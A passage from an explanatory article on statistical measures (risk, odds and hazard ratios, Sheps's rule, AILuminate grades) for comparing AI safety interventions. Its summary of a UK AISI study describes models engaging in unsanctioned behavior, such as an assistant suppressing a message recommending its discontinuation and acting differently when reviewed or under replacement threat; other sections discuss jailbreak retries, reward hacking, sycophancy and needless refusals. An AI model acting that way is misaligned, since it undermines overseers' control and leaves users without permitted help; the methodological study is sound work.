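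Comparing drops across different failures is much riskier. The system searches for queries that make the particular model it is repairing fail, with access to the failure rates of earlier queries. Each baseline therefore depends partly on how well that search went. A bigger drop for one failure could mean that the fine-tuning worked better there, or only that the search found queries that caused that failure more often.

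Outside benchmarks avoid the problem of using home-made queries, but their baselines can still differ. On an existing sycophancy test, the rate fell 26 points, from 68.0% to 42.0%. On a political neutrality test, where higher is better, the score rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. If the shortfall from 100% counts as the failure rate, it fell 24.7 points, from 54.3% to 29.6%. Sycophancy improved slightly more in points, though the 1.3-point difference is well within the margin of error. Political neutrality improved more in relative terms (45% against 38%).

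The result for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, is even harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues say that its sycophancy failure rate fell by "more than 2%" and call this less impressive than the Qwen result. A fall of two points would halve a baseline of 4% but reduce a baseline of 40% by only a twentieth. They do have a good explanation for a weak effect, which is that Llama easily lost general abilities during fine-tuning. With the settings chosen by hand for Qwen, its score on one knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%. The agent therefore devoted 85% of the training budget to ordinary data and only 15% to the safety problem.

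*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a later paper from the same fellowship program at Anthropic, accounts for the ceiling by dividing each improvement by the largest one possible, the distance from the baseline to a perfect score. When the score is the share of acceptable outputs, this equals the relative reduction, (p0 − p1)/p0. Averaged over several benchmarks, the paper's best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and 26% for sycophancy in the same small model. This measure is fairer to an intervention that starts from a low failure rate, but it does not show how many failures the intervention prevents. For example, closing 26% of the gap from a baseline failure rate of 60% prevents 156 failures per 1,000 outputs, while closing 96% from a baseline of 5% prevents 48.

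## Computing the relative reduction and choosing which outcome to count

The risk ratio, p1/p0, is 0.50 in ordinary use (A), 0.60 in the agent tasks (B) and 0.83 on the adversarial prompts (C). The relative reduction is one minus the risk ratio, and some AI papers call it the share of headroom closed.

### The standard error

Statisticians usually take the logarithm of a ratio before analyzing it, as the Cochrane handbook notes. On the log scale, halving a failure rate and doubling it are equal in size and opposite in direction.

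With f0 failures in n0 outputs without the intervention, and f1 failures in n1 outputs with it, the standard error of the log risk ratio is

√(1/f1 + 1/f0 − 1/n1 − 1/n0).

MedCalc's *Relative risk calculator* uses this formula, which needs at least one failure in each group. The lower limit of the 95% interval is the risk ratio divided by e^(1.96 × standard error), where e is about 2.718. The upper limit is the risk ratio multiplied by the same factor.

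In B, the standard error is √(1/120 + 1/200 − 2/1,000) = 0.106, and e to the power 0.209 is 1.23. The risk ratio therefore lies between 0.49 and 0.74, a relative reduction of 26% to 51%. In C, the reduction is between 13% and 20%. In A, the standard error is 0.546, and the interval runs from an 83% reduction to a 46% increase.

A has the narrowest interval of the three in percentage points but the widest in relative terms. When failures are rare, the precision of a relative reduction depends almost entirely on the number of failures observed, and A had only 15 in 2,000 outputs. Matching B's precision would take about 26,000 outputs per system.

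Using the same prompts for both systems can help here too. The standard error is then √[(b + c)/(f0 × f1)], where b is the number of prompts on which only the original system failed and c is the number on which only the modified system failed. If the intervention fixed five of A's ten failures and caused no new ones, the standard error drops to 0.316 and the risk ratio lies between 0.27 and 0.93.

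### What a 50% reduction means

The relative reduction suits interventions that stop a fixed share of failures. A filter that catches half of all undesired outputs, whatever the baseline, always has a relative reduction of 50%. A developer who trusts that figure can multiply to predict the failure rate in a new setting, so a baseline of 3% should fall to 1.5%. According to Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, two leading sets of medical guidelines recommend the same calculation to clinicians, combining a patient's own baseline risk with the risk ratio from trials.

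Without the baseline, a 50% reduction could mean a drop of half a percentage point (1% to 0.5%) or 40 points (80% to 40%). The BCcampus textbook *Fundamental Statistics* compares this to a sale, where a shopper who knows only that an item is 50% off can't tell whether it originally cost $20 or $20,000.

Experts are susceptible to this too. Colnet and colleagues cite two 1992 studies in which doctors' willingness to prescribe a treatment depended on the scale used to describe its effect. Readers often can't work out the absolute effect themselves. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (Shannin and Brumback, 2021) cites a survey of 222 medical papers, 35% of which didn't report the underlying risks anywhere.

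### Counting failures or acceptable outputs

Every output in the running example is either undesired or acceptable, so the share of one determines the share of the other. Even so, the choice of which share to use in the ratio can reverse the result.

| Context | Undesired outputs | Risk ratio | Acceptable outputs | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary use | 10 → 5 | 0.50 | 990 → 995 | 1.005 |
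| B: pressured agent tasks | 200 → 120 | 0.60 | 800 → 880 | 1.10 |
| C: adversarial prompts | 900 → 750 | 0.83 | 100 → 250 | 2.5 |

The intervention did best in A and worst in C when we count failures, but best in C and worst in A when we count acceptable outputs. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* points out that a ratio of two rates can't exceed the inverse of the baseline rate. In A, 99% of outputs were already acceptable, so the survival ratio can't exceed 1/0.99, or about 1.01, while the limit in C is 10.

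The same reversal occurs in the Automated Alignment Agent's results on outside benchmarks. Political neutrality improved more than sycophancy by the relative reduction in failures (45% against 38%), but sycophancy improved more by the relative rise in acceptable answers (81% against 54%). The published results give a failure rate for sycophancy and a score for political neutrality, so calculating relative changes directly from them would mean comparing a 38% fall in failures with a 54% rise in acceptable answers.

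### Why only some measures can reverse

Shannin and Brumback illustrate the reversal with an imaginary memory test taken after drinking tea. Among men, 70% pass after decaffeinated tea and 90% after caffeinated tea. Among women, the rates are 20% and 30%. Caffeine multiplies the pass rate by 1.29 for men and 1.50 for women, so it seems to help women more. But it multiplies the failure rate by 0.33 for men and 0.875 for women, so it seems to help men more. The absolute difference and the odds ratio show a larger effect for men whether one counts passes or failures.

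Counting the opposite outcome replaces every rate p with 1 − p. The absolute difference, p0 − p1, becomes p1 − p0, so only its sign changes. The odds ratio becomes its reciprocal. These changes are the same in every context, so whichever context had the larger effect still has it. The risk ratio, p1/p0, becomes (1 − p1)/(1 − p0), which can't be calculated from p1/p0 alone, so the order of the contexts can reverse, as it does in the memory test.

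As Shannin and Brumback proved, the other measures agree whenever the risk ratio and the survival ratio do. For interventions that lower the failure rate, the proof for the absolute difference is short, because

p0 − p1 = p0 × (relative reduction) = (1 − p0) × (survival ratio − 1).

Suppose the risk ratio is lower and the survival ratio is higher in context X than in context Y. The absolute reduction in the failure rate is then larger in X. This reduction equals both baseline failure rate × (1 − risk ratio) and baseline success rate × (survival ratio − 1). If X's baseline failure rate is at least as high as Y's, the first product is larger for X. If it is lower, the second product is larger for X. The odds ratio is also lower in X, because it is the risk ratio divided by the survival ratio.

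Rearranging the same equation gives a quick test for disagreement:

survival ratio − 1 = relative reduction × baseline odds.

If the context with the lower baseline has the larger relative reduction, the survival ratio will favor the other context unless the relative reductions differ by a larger factor than the baseline odds do. C's baseline odds are 891 times A's (9 against 0.0101), so both ratios would favor A only if A's relative reduction were more than 891 times C's. It is three times C's, and since it can't exceed 100%, it could be at most six times C's 17%.

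Disagreement is therefore much more likely when baselines are far apart. In Shannin and Brumback's simulations, the chance of full agreement rose from about 83% to 91% when they drew the random rates from between 0 and 0.1 instead of between 0 and 1. They warn that real rates aren't random draws, so these percentages don't predict how often results would reverse in published studies. Disagreement is probably more common than in the simulations for AI tests with baselines as far apart as 0.01% and 57%.

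Shannin and Brumback cite an example of this problem in official statistics. Under a US government definition of disparity, a racial gap in vaccination grew or shrank over the same period depending on whether one counted the vaccinated or the unvaccinated.

### Sheps's rule

Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, proposed a way to choose which outcome to count in her 1958 article, "Shall we count the living or the dead?" She recommended counting the people who suffer a bad outcome when a treatment makes it less common, and the people who escape it when a treatment makes it more common. For AI systems, that means using the risk ratio when an intervention lowers the failure rate and the survival ratio when the intervention raises it.

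Huitfeldt explains the reasoning with the example of the polio vaccine. If the vaccine never causes polio, the relative reduction is the share of people it protects among those who would otherwise have caught the disease. Similarly, if the intervention caused no new failures in B, it repaired 80 of the 200 outputs that would have failed, or 40%. The survival ratio compares those 80 outputs with the 800 that were acceptable anyway, so the resulting 10% isn't a share of any group that the intervention affected.

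Sheps used smoking as an example of a harmful influence. Smoking kills people who would otherwise have lived, so the natural comparison is with those people.

An AI intervention does this kind of harm when it makes a model refuse harmless requests. Suppose needless refusals rise from 2% to 4% on one set of harmless prompts, and the developer wants to predict the effect on another set, where the model already refuses 30%. The risk ratio is 2, which predicts 60%. Under Sheps's method, the developer would instead count the prompts that the model still answers. Their share fell from 98% to 96%, so the intervention eliminated about 2% of the answers. The same proportional loss on the second set would raise refusals to only about 31%. On a third set with a baseline of 60%, doubling would give an impossible 120%, while Sheps's method gives about 61%.

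The rule never predicts a rate below 0% or above 100%, because it multiplies a share by a number between 0 and 1. Using the survival ratio for an improvement can give a rate above 100%. For example, applying C's survival ratio of 2.5 to B, where 80% of outputs are already acceptable, would predict that 200% of them are acceptable.

### Huitfeldt's defense and the objections

Huitfeldt defends the rule by arguing that the ratio Sheps chose is more likely to stay the same across groups of patients. In his simple model, a hidden attribute, which he calls a switch, determines whether a drug works. For example, a drug might always work against one strain of bacteria and never against the rest. If that strain accounts for the same share of bad outcomes in two groups, the drug has the same risk ratio in both, even if one group is much sicker.

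For the survival ratio to stay constant instead, some patients would need an attribute that always causes the bad outcome *unless* they take the drug. Huitfeldt finds it hard to think of biological examples. He suggests that natural selection may have removed such attributes, since our ancestors had no modern drugs. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), a longer paper by Huitfeldt and colleagues, also uses causal models to work out when Sheps's preferred ratio is stable.

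The evolutionary argument doesn't carry over to AI, because the supposedly implausible mechanism is easy to build there. Suppose half of all prompts contain a jailbreak that always works, and an intervention removes it, so the model fails at its usual rate. If the usual rate is 10%, the intervention lowers failures from 55% to 10%. If the usual rate is 60%, it lowers them from 80% to 60%. The survival ratio is 2 in both cases, but the risk ratio is 0.18 in the first and 0.75 in the second.

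Colnet and colleagues partly support Sheps. They study a model inspired by Russian roulette, in which playing kills one in six of the people who would otherwise have lived. The survival ratio is five-sixths regardless of the players' other risks, while the absolute difference shrinks as those risks grow. In the corresponding model for beneficial treatments, the risk ratio stays constant. But they also show that outside such special cases, only the absolute difference can separate a treatment's effect from the baseline, and for yes-or-no outcomes it can do so only at some baselines.

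The relative reduction also no longer equals the share of failures repaired when an intervention causes new ones. If the intervention in A repaired all ten original failures and caused five others, the relative reduction would still be 50%, although the share repaired would be 100%. A filter that only blocks outputs can't cause new failures if the grader counts every blocked output as acceptable. Fine-tuning can cause new failures, so developers who use it should compare the original and fine-tuned models prompt by prompt.

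Researchers must also know the direction of the effect before they can choose a ratio. Huitfeldt suggests this may be one reason so few use the method. In A, the data are compatible with both a large reduction and an increase, so they don't show which ratio to use. Some statisticians have proposed measures that switch automatically between the two ratios. Shannin and Brumback object that these need a different interpretation on each side of zero and are mathematically awkward where they switch. They recommend reporting both ratios, with the underlying rates if possible, and discussing any disagreement.

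Evidence from medicine favors Sheps when the aim is to prevent something bad. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, another chapter of the Cochrane handbook, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) report that ratios of the adverse event vary less between studies than ratios of its absence. They add that no measure is always best and advise checking whether the choice of outcome changes the conclusion. For AI interventions, a reasonable default is to report the relative reduction for failures and the survival ratio for needless refusals, and to give the two underlying rates with each. Researchers should choose which outcome to count before they see the results, so they can't pick whichever looks better.

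### Safety grades based on a ratio

A ratio of failure rates can also compare two systems. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, uses one to grade chatbots in its AILuminate safety benchmark. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The benchmark sends each system single prompts designed to elicit harmful responses in 12 categories, and a group of AI models classifies each response as violating the benchmark's standard or not. Every grade except the highest depends on the system's violation rate divided by that of a reference system. The highest grade requires a violation rate of 0.1% or less.

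The table shows the thresholds, with two invented reference rates to show what they mean in practice.

| Grade | Rule | With a reference rate of 2% | With a reference rate of 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violations | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference | Up to 1% | Up to 0.2% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | 1% to 3% | 0.2% to 0.6% |
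| Fair | From 1.5 to under 3 times | 3% to 6% | 0.6% to 1.2% |
| Poor | At least 3 times | 6% or more | 1.2% or more |

These grades work only because the benchmark counts violations. With a reference rate of 2%, a system with 6% violations gets the lowest grade, yet its share of acceptable responses is 94%, only about 4% lower than the reference's 98%.

The grades also give little information about the size of an intervention's effect. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which lists the results for version 1.0, grades Mistral Large 24.11 Fair by itself and Good with output moderation. That change could mean a relative reduction of anywhere from almost nothing to 83%, depending on where in each band the two systems fell.

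### When the reference improves

The reference violation rate is the higher of the rates for the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. Ghosh and colleagues expect this rate to fall over time, which would raise the standard for every system. The same system, with 1% violations, would be graded Very Good against a 2% reference but only Fair against a 0.4% reference.

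A single new model could cause a drop like this. In the version 1.0 results, the small open model Gemma 2 9B is graded Very Good, which means it had at most half as many violations as the reference. If another accessible model matched it, the two would become the new reference pair, and the reference rate would fall by at least half. Every other system's ratio to the reference would at least double, and a system that had exactly matched the old reference would drop from Good to Fair or lower. Grades from different dates are therefore comparable only if the reference stayed the same or the violation rates are also available.

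The bands become very narrow as the reference rate approaches zero. At 0.2%, the Very Good band disappears, because any system with at most half as many violations qualifies as Excellent. Below about 0.03%, a system can pass the absolute test for Excellent with more than three times as many violations as the reference.

The official test uses 12,000 private prompts, according to MLCommons. If the reference had 4 violations in 12,000 responses, a system with 12 would be graded Excellent and a system with 13 would be graded Poor. The ratio of 13 to 4 is 3.25, but its 95% interval, treating the responses as independent, is about 1.1 to 10, which includes ratios graded Good, Fair and Poor. If the reference had no violations, the ratio would be undefined.

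MLCommons still uses the same scale. Its current description of the benchmark lists the original thresholds, and its draft jailbreak benchmark keeps the grading logic. An expansion announced in May 2025 added grades for more models and work on other languages (MLCommons, 2025).

The jailbreak benchmark also measures how far a system's safety deteriorates under attack, and the choice of outcome matters here too. Suppose attacks raise one system's failure rate from 1% to 10% and another's from 10% to 30%. The first system deteriorates more if we count failures, because its failure rate rises tenfold while the other's triples, but the second deteriorates more if we count acceptable outputs, because it loses 22% of them while the first loses 9%. By Sheps's rule, acceptable outputs are the better outcome to count here, because attacks turn acceptable outputs into failures.

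## Computing odds ratios and other log-scale measures

Odds ratios rank interventions in the same order whether researchers count failures or acceptable outputs, while switching between the two can reverse a ranking by risk ratio. Logistic regression also produces odds ratios, so they are common in studies of several influences on a failure rate at once. Their main weakness is that few readers understand odds intuitively.

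### From four counts to an interval

With f0 failures and a0 acceptable outputs without the intervention, and f1 and a1 with it, the odds ratio is

(f1 × a0) / (f0 × a1).

In the agent tasks (B), that is (120 × 800)/(200 × 880), or 0.545. Its natural logarithm, the log odds ratio, is −0.61. The standard error of the log odds ratio is

√(1/f0 + 1/a0 + 1/f1 + 1/a1).

The formula above can be derived from a single failure rate p, measured on n outputs. The log-odds are log[p/(1 − p)], and a small error in p changes them by 1/[p(1 − p)] times as much. The standard error of p is √[p(1 − p)/n], so the standard error of the log-odds is 1/√[np(1 − p)]. Its square is 1/(np) + 1/[n(1 − p)], or one over the number of failures plus one over the number of acceptable outputs. If the two systems' outputs are independent, their squared standard errors add, and the square root of the sum gives the formula.

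In B, the log odds ratio is −0.61 and its standard error is 0.125. Exponentiating the values 1.96 standard errors below and above −0.61 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.70 for the odds ratio. The interval is 0.26 to 0.43 on the adversarial prompts (C) and 0.17 to 1.46 in ordinary use (A).

The smallest of the four counts affects precision the most. In A it is the five failures with the intervention, and in C it is the 100 acceptable outputs without the intervention. On this scale, a test in which 99% of outputs fail is exactly as imprecise as one in which 1% fail.

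If both systems answered the same n prompts, the sum under the square root is too large, and the correction is to subtract

2n(ns − f0 × f1) / (f0 × a0 × f1 × a1),

where s is the number of prompts on which both systems failed. If the intervention repaired five of A's ten failures and caused no new ones, s is 5 and the standard error drops from 0.55 to 0.32.

### Why logarithms help

Ratios that represent a reduction all lie between 0 and 1, while those that represent an increase have no upper limit. Higgins and colleagues point out that odds ratios of 0.5 and 2 are opposites and should average to no effect, but their average is 1.25. An intervention that halved the odds of failure in one context and doubled them in another would therefore seem to raise the odds by 25% on average. Averaging the logarithms of the two ratios, −0.69 and 0.69, gives zero, which means no effect.

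Counting acceptable outputs instead of failures inverts the odds ratio, so only the sign of its logarithm changes. In C, the log odds ratio is −1.10 for failures and +1.10 for acceptable outputs. The standard error is the same for both because its formula uses all four counts in the same way. The log risk ratio changes in size as well as sign, from −0.18 for failures to +0.92 for acceptable outputs in C.

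### Risk ratios, odds ratios and orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a failure rate that falls from 1% to 0.01% has fallen by two orders of magnitude. The change in orders of magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of the risk ratio, or equivalently its natural logarithm divided by 2.303. These two logarithms differ only in their units, but the log odds ratio is a different measure.

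| Context | Log risk ratio | Orders of magnitude | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary use (1% to 0.5%) | −0.69 | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| B: pressured agent tasks (20% to 12%) | −0.51 | −0.22 | −0.61 |
| C: adversarial prompts (90% to 75%) | −0.18 | −0.08 | −1.10 |

When failures are rare, the survival ratio is close to 1, so the log risk ratio and the log odds ratio are nearly equal. For an intervention that lowers the failure rate, the log odds ratio is at most 1/(1 − p0) times the log risk ratio. That limit is 1.11 at a baseline of 10%, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%. For this reason, a common rule of thumb is to treat an odds ratio as a risk ratio only when the baseline failure rate is below about 10%.

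Confusing rates with odds can inflate a claim considerably. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, a factor of about 20, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. The odds of success fell by a factor of 133, or 2.1 orders of magnitude. Anyone who reports a reduction of "two orders of magnitude" should therefore specify whether it is in the rate or the odds.

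To turn an odds ratio back into a risk ratio, use the baseline:

risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − p0 + p0 × odds ratio).

For C this gives 0.333/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.333), or 0.83, the correct value. The formula is exact for odds ratios computed from raw counts, but only approximate for those that a regression has adjusted for other variables. The conversion requires the baseline, since an odds ratio of 0.5 lowers a baseline rate of 2% to 1%, 50% to 33%, and 98% to 96%.

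### The UK AI Security Institute's study

Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), measured all their effects on the log-odds scale. They studied what makes models engage in unsanctioned behavior, which means acting on their own in ways that violate norms or human intentions. One example is an assistant that suppresses a message that recommends discontinuing it.

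They varied 12 factors within their 11 test environments. Six were "strategic", in that they affect what a model pursuing some goal would gain or lose by misbehaving:

- whether the system prompt gives the model a goal
- whether people in the scenario have conflicting goals
- whether the model faces replacement or restriction
- whether someone will review its actions
- whether misbehaving would achieve anything
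- whether its reasoning is private

The other six were instructions not to misbehave, instructions about acting independently, advice on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag in which the model writes its reasoning.

In every run, the researchers drew each factor's value independently at random. They collected 628,653 samples across the 23 models, and the grader classed 132,669 of them (21%) as unsanctioned. The rate for a single model in a single environment ranged from zero to almost 100%. In 7,107 of 7,118 runs, for instance, Llama 3.3 70B recommended deploying a model despite evidence of cheating, though many models in that environment had failed to read all the evidence.

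With baselines this far apart, a drop in percentage points would mean something different in nearly every cell of the data. The researchers fitted a logistic regression instead:

log-odds of unsanctioned behavior = b + c1 + c2 + … + c12.

The intercept b sets the baseline, and each c is the amount that the current value of one factor adds to the log-odds. In the joint analysis of several models and environments, each model-environment pair had its own intercept, but all pairs shared the same c values. The odds ratio for switching a factor from one setting to another is e raised to the difference between the two settings' c values.

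The Bayesian regression started from a prior, a distribution of plausible values for each unknown, and updated it with the data. The prior for the intercepts centered on log-odds of −3, a failure rate of about 5%, and the prior for the effects centered on zero. When a model almost never misbehaved, the data could hardly move the estimates away from the priors. For this reason, the researchers left six of the 23 models out of one comparison.

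The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, setting up a conflict between goals, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, puts the effects of goals and goal conflicts at a factor of roughly 1.5. These two factors also had the most predictable effects. When an analysis of one model in one environment found a clear effect from either, it went in the expected direction 92% of the time. Threats to the model had less consistent effects, and the name of the reasoning tag had almost no effect.

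Whether misbehaving would achieve anything made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that models are not strongly driven by consequences, but add that this factor was often subtler than the goal conflicts, which took up several paragraphs of the scenario.

To compare the two groups of factors, they fitted the regression with the strategic factors alone, with the non-strategic factors alone, with both and with neither. They credited each group with the average of its improvement in fit when added first and when added second. The strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the total improvement, and for between 30% and 70% in most models. This split depends on which factors the researchers chose to include, so it is weak evidence about models in general. They found no clear trend with capability, apart from some evidence that more capable models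 are more sensitive to goal conflict. They caution that the effects may not carry over from these specially adjusted environments to ordinary use.

Most of these factors are features of a situation, but the instruction not to misbehave is a safety intervention. The same regression would work for any other intervention.

### The argument for odds ratios

Järviniemi and colleagues object to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, though the first is a much bigger relative change. The odds ratios are 5.2 and 1.17. They note that the changes from 1% to 2%, from 5% to 10%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds, and they consider it desirable for a measure to treat these changes as equal.

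The risk ratio and the odds ratio both show a much larger effect for a rise from 1% to 5% than for a rise from 50% to 54%, so that example doesn't help choose between them. They differ clearly near the top of the scale, where a rise from 96% to 98% gives a risk ratio of only 1.02 but an odds ratio of about 2.

One practical argument for the odds ratio is that applying it in a new context never gives an impossible rate, because adding any amount to the log-odds gives a rate between 0% and 100%. Applying a risk ratio can give a rate above 100%.

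Another argument for the odds ratio comes from how language models work. A model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score and converts the scores into probabilities. At the standard sampling setting (temperature 1), adding a fixed amount d to one token's score multiplies that token's odds by e^d, whatever its starting probability. If an intervention only raised the score of the word that opens a refusal, by the same amount on every prompt, the odds ratio for that word would be constant across contexts. This makes a constant odds ratio plausible but doesn't establish it, because real interventions change many scores over many tokens and the grader judges the whole output.

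### Readers mistake odds for risks

An odds ratio is always further from 1 than the corresponding risk ratio, so reading an odds ratio as a risk ratio exaggerates the effect, whether good or bad. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, examined 288 trials from five leading medical journals. Of the 193 with a yes-or-no main outcome, 24 reported an odds ratio for it, all without warning readers that it wasn't a risk ratio. In five of those 24, the log odds ratio was more than double the log risk ratio.

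Odds ratios and risk ratios can differ greatly when the outcome is common. In one trial of breathing support for very premature babies, a bad outcome occurred in 94.3% of one subgroup under the standard treatment and 89.0% under the alternative. The odds ratio is 0.49, which could be mistaken for a halving of the risk, but the relative risk fell by only 6%. In another case that Knol and colleagues cite, researchers studied doctors' referrals for a heart procedure and found an odds ratio of 0.6 for black patients compared with white patients, and for women compared with men. A newspaper reported that black patients and women were 40% less likely to be referred, when they were actually 7% less likely.

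People can misjudge odds ratios even when they know the measure can mislead. The blogger behind Slate Star Codex already distrusted odds ratios but still remembered one of 2.9 for antidepressants as a really big effect. The blog post gives the example of a drug that raises recovery from 30% to 60%, which doubles the recovery rate but has an odds ratio of 3.5.

The UK study has a mild version of the same problem. The paper says that an odds ratio of 2:1 "loosely" corresponds to doubling the rate of unsanctioned behavior, and UK AISI tells general readers that 1.5:1 roughly means a rate 1.5 times as high. This approximation is fair in the seven environments where the overall rate was about 10% or less, but less accurate in the other four, where overall rates were between 27% and 51%. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises a baseline rate of 50% to 60%, which is only 1.2 times as high. It would raise Claude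 Haiku 4.5's 89% rate as an email assistant only to 92%.

### Equal odds ratios can have unequal consequences

Lowering a failure rate from 98% to 96% gives nearly the same odds ratio as lowering it from 2% to 1%, but even a reader who understands odds may doubt that the two deserve the same score. If an attacker keeps trying until something works, lowering the rate from 2% to 1% raises the average number of attempts from 50 to 100. Lowering it from 98% to 96% raises the average from 1.02 to 1.04, which the attacker would not notice.

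The change near the top could still be informative for a developer. It halves the odds of failure, and if each later version of the intervention halves them again, the failure rate will eventually become low. So the odds ratio can be a reasonable measure of progress on an intervention that isn't yet useful. The absolute difference is better for deciding whether to deploy it.

### A common effect is an assumption

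The regression reports one effect per factor because the researchers let only the intercepts vary between models and environments. The pooled fit therefore could not show whether a factor mattered more in one model or environment than in another.

Other results in the study suggest that effects did vary. More irrelevant material raised unsanctioned behavior in Anthropic's models, lowered it in Meta's and did almost nothing in Google's, so a single estimate for all models would average opposite effects. The goal-conflict result depends heavily on one environment, in which a user asks the model to email an objection to a purchase of computer chips. In that environment, the newest Claude models almost never disobeyed without a goal conflict, but with a conflict they often asked for clarification instead of sending the email. When Järviniemi and colleagues reran the analysis without the four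 environments where it was debatable whether the behavior was wrong, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

They also checked the regression's fit. For a few model-environment pairs, they ran each configuration 30 times to estimate how much of the variation was predictable from the configuration. A regression with extra, environment-specific factors captured about half of this predictable variation on average, and the 12-factor version often captured much less. They made one exploratory search for interactions (cases where one factor changes the effect of another) and found nothing significant.

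A better statistical model would let each factor's effect vary between environments around an average. The researchers describe this option but say it would have needed many more environments than they could build. Instead they weighted the data so that each LLM counted equally and variants of one scenario counted for less, which they call "somewhat unprincipled". *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a member of the team, also describes the experimental design as rigid and suggests judging such statistical models by how well they predict behavior in environments not used to fit them. This would also be a good test of a shared odds ratio.

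Whether an effect seems to vary depends partly on the scale. According to *Distributional interaction*, odds ratios can suggest an interaction where risk ratios show none, even for diseases that affect fewer than 5% of people. The distortion is much worse at high baselines. An intervention that halved the failure rate everywhere would have an odds ratio of 0.50 in A, 0.44 in B and 0.09 in C, so a regression on the odds scale would make it look far more effective against adversarial prompts. An odds ratio computed from pooled counts can also differ from the odds ratio within each context, even when that ratio is the same in every context.

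### The per-attempt hazard ratio

Neither the odds ratio nor the risk ratio stays the same when an attacker gets more attempts. For k independent attempts, the best-of-k rate is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that every output is acceptable is therefore (1 − p)^k, and the logarithm of that is k × log(1 − p). Dividing the logarithm with the intervention by the logarithm without it cancels k and leaves

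per-attempt hazard ratio = log(1 − p1) / log(1 − p0).

The table shows what happens in A as the number of attempts grows.

| Attempts per prompt | At least one failure, without the intervention | With the intervention | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Per-attempt hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
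| 1,000 | 99.996% | 99.3% | 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.50 |

After 1,000 attempts, the intervention appears to have almost no effect by the risk ratio and a very large effect by the odds ratio, although its effect on each attempt has not changed. The hazard ratio is 0.57 in B and 0.60 in C, so the order of the two contexts is the same as with the relative reduction, but the gap between them is much smaller.

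In medicine, a hazard is the risk per unit of time among people who haven't yet had the event. Here, attempts take the place of time. Medical reviewers use the same formula when a trial reports only how many patients survived to a certain date. *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials* estimated hazard ratios for childhood cancer treatments this way.

The same formula can predict a survival rate from a hazard ratio. *Practical methods for incorporating summary time-to-event data into meta-analysis* gives a bladder cancer example in which 58% of patients survived two years without the new treatment and the hazard ratio was 0.85. Raising 0.58 to the power 0.85 gives a predicted survival rate of 63% with the treatment. Before the intervention, 10.7% of B's prompts would get through ten attempts without a failure. Raising 0.107 to the power 0.573 gives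 a prediction of 27.9% after it, which is a best-of-10 failure rate of 72.1%. A reader can therefore compute the hazard ratio from two published best-of-k rates without knowing k, provided both systems had the same number of attempts.

The standard error of the log hazard ratio is

√( p0 / [n0(1 − p0)L0²] + p1 / [n1(1 − p1)L1²] ),

where L0 is log(1 − p0) and L1 is log(1 − p1). In B it is 0.116, and the hazard ratio lies between 0.46 and 0.72. To estimate hazard ratios by regression, researchers can replace the log-odds with the complementary log-log, log[−log(1 − p)]. On that scale, extra attempts add log k to every baseline and leave the effect of the intervention alone.

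### When prompts differ

All of this assumes that every prompt in a context has the same failure probability. Suppose instead that nine in ten of A's prompts never cause a failure and the remaining tenth cause one 10% of the time. The one-shot rate is still 1%. If the intervention halves the failure probability on each prompt that can cause a failure, the one-shot rate falls to 0.5%, as before.

With 100 attempts, though, almost every vulnerable prompt produces a failure, with or without the intervention. The best-of-100 rate falls only from 10.0% to 9.9%, whereas the formula predicted a fall from 63% to 39%. The hazard ratio computed from 10.0% and 9.9% is 0.99, even though the intervention halves the risk of failure on each attempt at a vulnerable prompt. The formula is wrong here because it applies the average p to every prompt, while the robust prompts never fail. The share of prompts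 that produce no failure in k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over prompts, which is larger than (1 − average p)^k whenever p varies between prompts.

An intervention could also lower the one-shot failure rate from 1% to 0.5% by completely fixing half of the vulnerable prompts and leaving the other half unchanged. The best-of-100 rate would then fall from 10% to 5%. This intervention is far more valuable against a persistent attacker than the one that halves every probability, but testers need to sample each prompt many times to distinguish the two. A simple check is to compute the hazard ratio at several values of k. If the ratio moves toward 1 as k grows, the intervention is mostly delaying failures. If the ratio stays about the same, the one-shot result is a better predictor of what happens under repeated attempts.

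Attempts on a single prompt may not be independent either. An attacker who learns from each refusal is more likely to succeed on the tenth attempt than on the first, and formulas that assume a fixed p don't account for this.

### Log-likelihoods on fixed outputs

All the measures so far work only if the model sometimes fails. Because a language model assigns a probability to any text, even text it would almost never produce, researchers can instead choose an output in advance and measure how much more or less likely an intervention makes it. This requires no sampling or grader, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models may not provide.

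Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use such a measure to stop fine-tuning from eroding a model's safety. They take a set of harmful or sensitive prompts, each with a safe response, and compute for each pair

degradation = log(probability of the safe response before fine-tuning) − log(probability after).

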